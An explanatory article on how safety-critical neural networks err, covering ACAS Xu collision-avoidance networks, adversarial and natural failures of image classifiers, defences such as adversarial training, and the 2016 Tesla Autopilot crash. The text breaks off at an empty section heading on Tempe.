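# Erroneous behaviour in safety-critical neural networks: image recognition and the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system

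## What counts as an error in a neural network?

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear step. A training procedure sets the weights from examples. Such networks label photographs, look for disease in X-rays and detect pedestrians for cars, and researchers have proposed using them to give turn advice to aircraft. They usually do these jobs well, but they give wrong outputs on some inputs, and in a vehicle, hospital or aircraft a single wrong output can kill someone.

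Much of what researchers know about such errors comes from image recognition and from a set of small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system looks up its turn advice in a very large table, and the networks are an early research prototype of a replacement for that table. Researchers found the reported errors in these networks through analysis and simulation, not in aircraft in service.

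### From numbers to a decision

Take a network with two inputs, two "hidden" nodes in the middle and two outputs, A and B. Each hidden node multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies the ReLU, or rectified linear unit: max(0, x), which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. With the inputs 1 and 2, and some weights chosen for the example, the hidden nodes come to

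h₁ = max(0, 2·1 − 1·2 + 1) = max(0, 1) = 1

h₂ = max(0, 1·1 − 1·2) = max(0, −1) = 0

and the outputs, which are plain weighted sums, to

A = h₁ + 3h₂ = 1

B = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.9 = 1.1

B is larger, so the network's answer is B, which completes one forward pass. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the step for a whole hidden layer as Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ is the column of node values in layer i, Wᵢ the table of weights and Bᵢ the column of biases. Larger networks repeat the same step with more numbers. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, 300 ReLU nodes in six layers and five outputs, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report of a contest that still uses these networks as a test problem. In the ACAS Xu networks, the answer is the output with the smallest value.

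If A and B stand for "cat" and "dog", the toy network is a classifier, which assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. If they stand for "turn left" and "turn right" and a machine or a pilot acts on them, it is a learned controller. The arithmetic is identical, but a controller's output changes its next input. If a controller turns an aircraft the wrong way, it faces a different and probably worse encounter a second later, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next photograph it receives.

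Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those given in the training examples, and the gradient of the loss shows which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. Training adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction, then repeats these steps. The examples are finite, and people assume the network will also behave well on inputs between and beyond them. The loss is usually an average over the examples, so a rare kind of example has little effect on the weights.

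### Four standards

A neural network's output is wrong only relative to some standard. Researchers compare outputs with a human label, a reference table, a written property, or what happens in the world, and the same output can be an error by one of these standards but not by another.

For images, the usual standard is the human label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines error formally using an oracle O that gives every image its true label. A classifier f errs on an image x when f(x) ≠ O(x). But O is a person or a panel of people, and their recorded labels contain mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviews all 676 apparent mistakes that one large classifier made on a 20,000-image part of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.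 In 298 cases, a panel of five found that the classifier was right, the answer was unclear or the label was at fault. For example, an image labelled "bee" that the classifier labelled "fly" showed a bee-fly, which is a type of fly. The panel rated about 40% of the remaining 378 as major mistakes, obvious to anyone who knows the categories, such as a picture of dough that the classifier labelled a jigsaw puzzle.

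Comparing a network's output with a correct label does not show how dangerous an error is. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that the usual scores penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. The first miss counts as an error under the label standard but harms nobody. They estimated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error in two public driving datasets, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for concern. The share depends on the thresholds, but the range suggests that label errors and danger are only loosely connected. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) treats a perception error as relevant to safety if and only if it changes the safety decision of the vehicle's planning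 software. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes the opposite mismatch, in which slight perception errors leave the quality score near its maximum but still make the planner break the driving rules.

Using a reference table as the standard removes the need for a human judge, but the table itself is imperfect. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simplified open-source relative of ACAS Xu, takes the table as the formal ground truth and requires the network to agree with it at every state in the grid. Because the network's task is to compress the table, it is trained and tested on the same complete set of data, which would be a mistake in most machine learning. In simulations by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*,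 aircraft that followed the ACAS Xu table still had a near mid-air collision (loss of both vertical separation and 500 feet of horizontal separation) in about 1.5 of every 10,000 encounters. In one encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and the aircraft avoided a near mid-air collision, yet those early alerts count as errors if the table is the standard. Julian and colleagues picked this encounter as an illustration, so it shows only that such cases exist.

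A written property is a precise statement of what the network must output for every input in some region. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output. A network N satisfies the property if Ψ(N(x)) holds whenever Φ(x) does. For ACAS Xu, Φ might be "the intruder is straight ahead and approaching" and Ψ "the advisory is not clear of conflict". Formal verification can prove by computation whether such a statement holds for infinitely many inputs at once. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls properties like the ACAS Xu example domain-specific, because they depend on what the inputs mean, and distinguishes them from geometric properties, which do not. The standard property for images is geometric and requires the label to stay the same when no pixel changes by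 more than some small amount.

A classifier can keep its label constant under small changes to an image and still be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could shift the output from the correct label. They then altered digits within that limit until people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but the property required a constant label even where the correct label had changed. A property can also be too strict. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the ACAS Xu networks broke a rule about distant, slow intruders, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

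The last of the four, the outcome, matters most in the end and is the hardest to attribute to a single output. ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second, so the next advisory may correct a bad one, and a series of advisories that each satisfy every written property may still end in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, simulated the prototype networks with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories and an intruder that only flies straight. They found an encounter in which the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Most verification work had checked properties of a single run of the network (open-loop), whereas a collision depends on how the network and two moving aircraft behave over time (closed-loop).

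### Averages and worst cases

A system that makes a million decisions a day and is right 99.9% of the time makes 1,000 errors a day. Suppose 2,000 of those decisions arise in dangerous situations. If the errors fall at random, about two of them occur in those situations. If all 1,000 occur there, the network is wrong half the time when it matters, yet its accuracy is still 99.9% (0.998 × 100% + 0.002 × 50%). Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, make the general point that aggregate accuracy often obscures how the mistakes are distributed.

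Real classifiers can come close to the second system. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist on the team noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the positive test cases had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats this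 kind of failure as an open problem in medical imaging, partly because developers often lack the records they need to identify the patients on whom a network performs poorly.

The ACAS Xu figures show a similar pattern. Julian and colleagues first trained a single large network, whose advisory differed from the table's in only 2.02% of states. Where the table called for a turn, however, their training method preserved the advisory only 90% to 94% of the time. The table presumably calls for a turn in a minority of states, but those are the states in which the system has to act.

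Errors are likely to be concentrated in dangerous situations because these are rare and so supply few examples, which have little effect on the average loss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note a similar pattern in medicine, where serious disease is generally less common than mild disease.

More testing is of limited help. Accuracy is an average over inputs drawn from some distribution, while a safety requirement usually covers every input in a region, which a sample cannot establish. Even if a network passed 1.5 million random tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be about one in 500,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or two errors a day in a system that makes a million decisions daily. Katz and colleagues judged 1.5 million simulated encounters insufficient for this reason. Bak and Tran later ran batches of that size with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about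 17 near mid-air collisions per batch, or roughly one in 88,000 encounters. Their systematic search, which works backwards from the collision, usually found one in under a minute.

### Brittleness

In the toy network above, lowering the first input from 1 to 0.9 makes h₁ 0.8 and leaves h₂ at 0, so A is 0.8, B is 0.7, and the answer flips from B to A. The flip is an error if the right answer is B for both inputs. It may not be an error, because any function that chooses between two answers has to switch somewhere, and the right answer may switch there too. A network is brittle when a small or ordinary change to its input makes a correct answer wrong. The change may be tiny and deliberate, as in an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. It may also be rain or a different make of scanner. Stability alone doesn't prevent errors.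 Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and an overly stable classifier still labels it 3.

Calling a network brittle requires knowing where the right answer changes, which is much harder to define for images than for ACAS Xu. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and nobody has an exact definition of which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian. Measuring the distance between images does not solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure which always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports from experience that people instead verify small neighbourhoods around the images they have. It says that a requirement covering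 all inputs can be stated only for simple problems with few inputs, and gives ACAS Xu as an example.

An ACAS Xu network has five continuous inputs, each with a physical meaning, and the full set of networks is based on a table that gives an answer at 120 million grid points. At any of these points, one can check whether the network is wrong by looking up the answer. Between grid points, the original system uses the entry at the nearest point, so its advice changes abruptly, while the network's scores vary smoothly. Where the two disagree there, someone has to decide which is in error.

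## How do image classifiers fail in tests, and why?

Photographs have no counterpart to the ACAS Xu table, so most tests start with a picture whose label is known and change it in a way that should not affect the label. The change may be an invisible adjustment to the pixels, an added sticker, added fog, or turning a school bus on its side.

The best-known tests date from 2013 to 2019. Their error rates describe the networks of those years. Later networks are far more accurate on ordinary images, and the tests did not cover vision-language models, which take text as well as images. Researchers have to test newer networks to learn how robust they are, because even in those years gains in ordinary accuracy did not always make networks more robust. The old tests still matter for the kinds of error they exposed and the explanations researchers drew from them.

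### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". They found such images by turning training around: their search held the weights fixed and adjusted the image. Given an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and some wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r for which

f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

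It is hard to compute the smallest change r that makes a classifier give an image x a chosen wrong label l. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" instead minimises c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any answer other than l, and adjusts c until the classifier outputs l.

For every image and network tested, the search found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier from 2012, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich". The change averaged 0.0065 per pixel over 64 examples, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

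Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes of a similar size calculated separately for each image. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 nodes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 1.54% of the test images. Calculated changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gave an error rate of 0%, and noise of 0.3 gave 4.3%, so testing with random noise alone would have missed this weakness.

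Some altered images also misled networks other than the one they were made for. The fraction that did so, which Szegedy and colleagues call "relatively large", varied a good deal. Digits altered to fool the 200-node network caused an error rate of 20.3% in a similar network with 100-node layers, but only 2.7% in one of a different design. Fooling a very simple linear classifier took about twice as much distortion, and the resulting digits caused error rates between 34% and 48% in the three multilayer networks. An attacker can therefore prepare an image on one network and use it against another, and two networks that check each other's answers may share the same mistake.

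The original search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the loss J would respond to a change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. With ε = 0.25 on the handwritten digits, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error rate was about 87% with ε = 0.1. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for ε from 2 to 32, so larger steps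 added little.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes nearly invisible patterns, each of which changes a network's label for most natural images it is added to. An attacker therefore does not need to compute a separate change for each image. The patterns also worked well on other networks.

### Confident labels for meaningless images

A classifier usually gives a confidence with its label. A function called softmax turns the network's scores into these confidences, which are positive and add up to 100% across the available labels. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has 1,000 labels, none of which means "something else".

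Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that no person would recognise but that a network would label with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes a population of images and keeps the image with the highest confidence so far for each label. With a network that classifies handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the network labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

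AlexNet was harder to fool with images that looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only about 22%, although 45 labels reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then generated images from formulas that favour symmetry and repetition, and the median rose to 88% after 5,000 generations. People who know the label can see some connection between it and the image. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. When the researchers deleted some of the repeated elements, the confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that it depended on the number of familiar parts and little on their arrangement.

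Their main explanation is that a classifier learns where to draw the boundaries between labels, but not how likely an image is to occur. The region it assigns to "starfish" extends far beyond any photograph of a starfish, and it labels images deep inside that region with high confidence, however strange they look.

Retraining gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling images" label, trained a new network on the enlarged data, and ran the evolution again. On the digits this didn't help even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet the median confidence dropped from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round. But when they showed the new network 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formula, it labelled 45 of them "fooling images", so it had learned at least partly to detect the drawing method. Averaging the outputs of three differently designed networks did not solve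 the problem either, because evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 labels.

These results undermine a common safety design, in which a machine acts on its own when its confidence is high and otherwise calls for help. Confidence is still useful, because evolved images don't appear on real roads, but a high value doesn't by itself show that an input resembles anything in the training data.

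### Stickers on road signs

Changes of one or two brightness steps might seem irrelevant to a car, because an attacker would have to alter the image inside its computer, and a camera could not reliably pick up such small differences on a real object. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore gave up invisibility and designed stickers that look like graffiti. They searched for one pattern δ that would work in many photographs of the same stop sign, taken at different distances and angles, by minimising

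λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over images i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The mask M confines the pattern to chosen patches of the sign, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. NPS is a penalty for colours a printer cannot reproduce. Tᵢ moves and tilts the pattern to match the sign in photograph i, and y* is the label the attacker wants, here a speed limit of 45.

The researchers tested the stickers on a sign classifier with 91% accuracy, photographing the sign at 15 combinations of angle and distance, from 5 to 40 feet away. Black and white stickers in an abstract design produced the speed-limit label in all 15 photographs, and stickers that imitated graffiti lettering did so in 10. The researchers then filmed the sign with the abstract stickers from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier gave the speed-limit label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second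 classifier, with 95.7% accuracy, labelled the stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 12 of the 15 photographs and in 87.5% of the frames. Both classifiers had labelled the stop sign well without stickers, so the stickers caused the errors.

The set-up favoured the attacker in some ways. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the weights, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during the search. When they cropped more or less at random, the attacker's label appeared in 70% of cases for one classifier and 60% for the other. But the classifiers still failed to recognise the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, and a car that misses a stop sign is dangerous whichever wrong label the classifier gives.

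A more serious objection is that the altered signs were tested on a classifier, which labels a picture that someone has already cropped. A car needs a detector, which finds objects in the whole scene and labels them as they grow larger from frame to frame. Lu and colleagues tested the altered signs on detectors and found that the signs did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) repeats that finding and proposes a different attack, in which the attacker sticks small dots on the camera lens instead of altering the signs. However, Eykholt and colleagues cite later work of their own in which an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

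### Bad weather, odd angles and hard photographs

Attackers are rare, whereas fog is common. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate two quantities that people often call by the same name. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy under the worst small change δ of size less than b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

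Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over ordinary kinds of damage c, such as blur or snow:

average over c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

ImageNet-C measures corruption robustness by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, at five levels of severity. The kinds include sensor noise, motion blur, snow, frost, fog and heavy image compression. A network's score for each kind is its total error over the five levels, as a percentage of AlexNet's total error on the same images. The final score is the mean over all 15 kinds. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

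ResNet-50, a network from a few years later, scored 76.7. Its error rate on undamaged images was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55 to 100. If its robustness had improved as much as its accuracy, its score on damaged images would also have been close to 55. It scored 57 on changes of brightness, but 66 on fog, 78 on snow and 89 on the blur of frosted glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how far each network's error rose above its own error on clean images, and by that measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. Better networks made fewer errors in fog mainly because they made fewer errors on all images. Training on damaged images gives limited help, since earlier work that they review found that a network trained on one type of blur did not generalise to other types.

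*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who argue that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it treats each corrupted image as if the classifier had seen no similar ones before. A car that has driven through fog for ten minutes, for example, has seen thousands of foggy frames and could adapt to them. This criticism is fair for long exposure, but it doesn't apply to the first seconds after a car leaves a tunnel into low sun.

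In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed the pose of objects rather than the image quality. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, against a plain background. In ordinary views, Google's Inception-v3 classifier labelled 83% of the renderings correctly, slightly more than its 77% on real photographs, so rendering did not itself reduce accuracy. When the objects were positioned and rotated at random, the classifier's median accuracy per object was 3%. Rotating an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly classified pose could cause an error.

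The 3% figure comes from random poses, so it does not measure how often a classifier would fail in traffic. Most buses stay upright, and some of the random poses put the object very close to the camera or show it from underneath, where a person might not recognise it either. But vehicles do overturn, and it is especially important that a self-driving car recognise one as an obstacle. The errors also transferred to other networks far more often than those caused by the pixel changes of Szegedy and colleagues. Two other ImageNet classifiers mislabelled more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, and a detector trained on different photographs mislabelled 75.5%. Confidence helped somewhat to distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, with medians of 0.41 and 0.21 respectively. When Alcorn and colleagues added the mislabelled poses to the training data, the network did not generalise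 well to new 3D models of the same kinds of object.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of classifiers on unaltered photographs. The researchers downloaded photographs from public websites, discarded every one that a ResNet-50 classifier labelled correctly, and picked clear images from the rest by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The classifier filter left 8,925, a second filter for variety left 1,452, and they chose 80 of those. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories. Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of the usual ImageNet photographs in these categories. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used in the selection, correctly labelled about 2% of ImageNet-A. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%, based on graduate students who had memorised the categories.

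Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs because they were hard, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how often networks fail on photographs in general. It does show that different networks fail on the same photographs. Ten times as much training data of the same sort helped only a little, raising accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Changing the network's design helped more, and Hendrycks and colleagues call this a promising path.

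### Steering in simulated rain

The tests described so far used networks that name an object. Two projects in 2017 tested networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle, and both called the failures they found "erroneous behaviors". Both had difficulty deciding which steering angles counted as wrong, because there is no single right value and nobody wanted to label thousands of new images by hand.

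*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared networks with one another. Its tool starts from an ordinary image for which several networks give the same answer, then uses gradients to change the image until one network's answer differs from the others. In a test of three driving networks, the tool was allowed only to brighten or darken the whole image evenly. From 2,000 starting images, it found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three networks. In one case, a network steered left for the original image but right, towards a guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

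A disagreement shows that at least one network is probably wrong, but not which one. The method also misses cases where all the networks make the same mistake. Szegedy and Alcorn found that errors transfer between networks, which suggests that such cases are common.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied nine transformations to road images, including rain, fog, blur, rotation and changes of contrast. Each network's steering had to stay roughly the same as on the original image, as a sensible driver's would. Three of the best networks from a public self-driving contest broke this rule thousands of times. The rule is reasonable for a small change in lighting but only approximate, because rotating or shifting the camera image may require a real correction in steering.

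Both projects also tried to measure how thorough a test is. Software engineers often count how many lines of a program their tests have run. Pei and colleagues found that ten random images ran every line of the code but activated less than 4% of the nodes in the driving networks, so they proposed counting activated nodes instead, a measure they called neuron coverage. It is a better guide than counting lines but still a weak one, because a test set may activate every node at some time and never produce the combination of active nodes that leads to an error.

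Tian and colleagues write that many of the errors could lead to fatal crashes. However, both tools fed the networks recorded images, and no real or simulated car responded to the steering. These open-loop tests therefore cannot show which wrong steering angles the network would have corrected at the next frame.

### Why do small changes have large effects?

Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to simple addition. Take the 150,528 input numbers of a 224-by-224 colour photograph and a score that is a plain weighted sum of them, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Now move each input by 1/255, a single brightness step, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every input then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

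150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the directions are random, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The worst direction is therefore almost 400 times as effective as random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds of one label against another, and the network starts with 95% confidence in the right one. The worst-direction shift of 5.9 against that label cuts the confidence to about 5%, while the noise shift of 0.015 changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In general, if each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have average size m, the worst-direction shift is ε·m·n. Image classifiers are vulnerable because they have so many inputs.

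This account explains why random noise had so little effect in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, and why a single step along the gradient is enough to fool a network. It also fits the finding that a classifier with no hidden layers mislabelled 99.9% of the digits at ε = 0.25, so adversarial examples cannot come only from the complexity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave in much the same way because their designers choose near-linear components, such as the ReLU, to make the networks easy to train.

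One objection to the linear account is that a large number of inputs does not by itself make a classifier fragile. The score for the unaltered picture is also a sum over 150,528 inputs, so it may grow with the size of the image too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the account more directly. A ReLU network is linear in pieces. Within a piece, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the effective weights change when a ReLU switches between zero and a positive value. The paper computes exactly where these switches occur on the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. On the linear account, both images should lie in the same piece, but they lay in different ones, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the account.

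That seems right about the account as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it. A weaker version could still hold, in which many small changes to the pixels add up even though the slope varies along the way. The gradient at the original image only has to roughly predict the slope further on, and the success of the one-step attack suggests that it often does.

The arithmetic also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) summarises a 2019 proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples are a by-product of "non-robust features" in the data. These are patterns that help to predict the label, in test images as well as training images, but that a tiny change can reverse. Suppose that photographs of cats in some collection tend to have a faint texture that people don't notice. Using the texture lowers the loss,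 just as using ears and whiskers does, so a network can learn to rely on it. An attacker can then make the network classify a dog as a cat by adding the texture. On this view, the error comes from a real pattern in the data that people would not want the network to rely on, not from a malfunction. The proposal also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separate networks trained on similar images would learn the same patterns.

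People may be able to recognise some of the patterns that fool image classifiers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that attacks produced on many different networks. Averaging largely cancelled out the peculiarities of the individual networks, and recognisable shapes emerged, including the outline of a frog. At least part of what fools a network is therefore a weak version of something people would also recognise, although the paper adds that its results do not rule out other causes. *Natural Adversarial Objects* calls the question an open research problem.

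### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning is the usual explanation for errors that invisible textures cannot account for, such as failing on an overturned bus or a clear photograph of a dragonfly. Geirhos and colleagues set out this explanation in 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to their photographs. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can label most of them correctly by recognising grass. This shortcut works on any test set where cows also usually stand on grass, but fails on a cow on a beach. The chest drains that accompanied collapsed lungs in the X-ray data of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues may have provided a similar shortcut.

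Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of misclassified photographs and found that networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and wood with nails. In successive frames of an alligator swimming, the predicted label switched between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. They also cite two experiments by other groups. In one, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in ImageNet pictures and concluded that networks rely on texture and underuse shape. In the other, classifiers that had no information about where each patch of an image belonged still performed competitively on the ImageNet test, so a network can do well on it without recognising how an object's parts fit together.

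Much of the evidence for shortcuts comes from researchers looking at errors and guessing at causes, and a shortcut is easy to find after the fact in almost any misread photograph. The pose experiments by Alcorn and colleagues are a better test because they removed the background altogether. The networks still failed, so reliance on the background cannot be the only cause. Reliance on familiar views could explain these failures, since the training photographs mostly show a bus from the front or the side. The network was far more accurate across poses for ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every angle, as one would expect if unfamiliar views were to blame.

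Non-robust features and shortcuts differ mainly in scale. In both cases, training favours any pattern that predicts the label in the collected data, and a high score on more data of the same kind cannot show which patterns the network uses. This may also explain why a larger training set helped so little on ImageNet-A, since it contained more examples of the same patterns.

### Training on the errors

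Adversarial training is the main practical defence against small deliberate changes. In the version of Goodfellow and colleagues, each training step attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on the attacked one:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

Adversarial training generates new attacks at every step because the network's weights change. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it lowered the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as expected, because the effects of random changes to the pixels tend to cancel out. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

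Adversarial training has drawbacks. It needs extra computation at every step, and Goodfellow and colleagues got their best results with 1,600 nodes per layer, where the original network had 240. In their experiment, the error rate on unaltered images fell from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%, but handwritten digits are an easy task that a network can fit almost perfectly. From their analysis of a simpler model, they warn that adversarial training makes the fit worse when a model already fits its examples poorly. Photographs are much harder to fit, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. The non-robust features account predicts this kind of loss, because a network that resists all changes of size ε can't use patterns that such changes can reverse, even when those patterns help to label ordinary images. If ε is too large, the network also learns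 to ignore changes that matter, such as those that made people read the digits of Tramèr and colleagues as a different number.

A high score against attacks can also mislead, because an attack is a search for errors and may miss some. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. The fast gradient sign method, for example, tries a single point near each image, in a direction calculated from the slope at the image itself. A network may classify that point correctly but misclassify another just as close. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that new attacks often defeated new defences quickly, with some exceptions on small images. They found that one defeated defence, adversarial logit pairing, still made a network's answers considerably more stable under ordinary changes such as tilt and brightness, so a defence may be worth having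 even if it fails against attacks.

A tester also cannot try every variation of an image. If each of the 150,528 inputs in a small photograph can go down one brightness step, stay the same or go up one, there are about 3 to the power of 150,528 versions of that photograph, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Showing that a network labels all of them correctly requires a proof that covers the whole set at once.

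## Where has image recognition failed in vehicles, hospitals and aviation?

Researchers design tests such as ImageNet-C to make networks fail, while accident investigators start from the harm and trace everything that contributed to it. In an automated car, the perception system turns sensor readings into a list of objects, and the planner decides how to move. A human driver is often supposed to supervise both, and a company decides where people may use the system. Any of these can cause a crash, but usually several contribute.

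Two US agencies publish most of the detailed evidence on road crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates causes and can only recommend changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates carmakers and can require recalls. Both tend to describe cameras, radar and software without identifying which output came from a neural network. The crashes are therefore direct evidence about perception systems, but the role of neural networks usually has to be inferred.

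### A lorry across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the refrigerated trailer of a lorry crossing its path on a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died (NTSB, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017). He was using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of cruise control and lane keeping. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* reports that the emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver took no action either.

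The NTSB found that Autopilot "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck" crossing the car's path, according to ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation led to fatal Tesla crash*. Tesla had suggested at the time that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, which would be a perception error much like those in the fog and brightness tests. The NTSB's findings point to a more basic problem, because more training images of white trailers would not have helped a system that was not designed to recognise crossing traffic.

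The two agencies judged the car by different standards. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that NHTSA found no defect and ordered no recall because the owner had ignored warnings to stay in control. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. The NTSB also criticised the lack of safeguards to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. On this account, the car's perception limited what it could do, and the driver and the company let it operate beyond that limit.

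### Changing labels in Tempe

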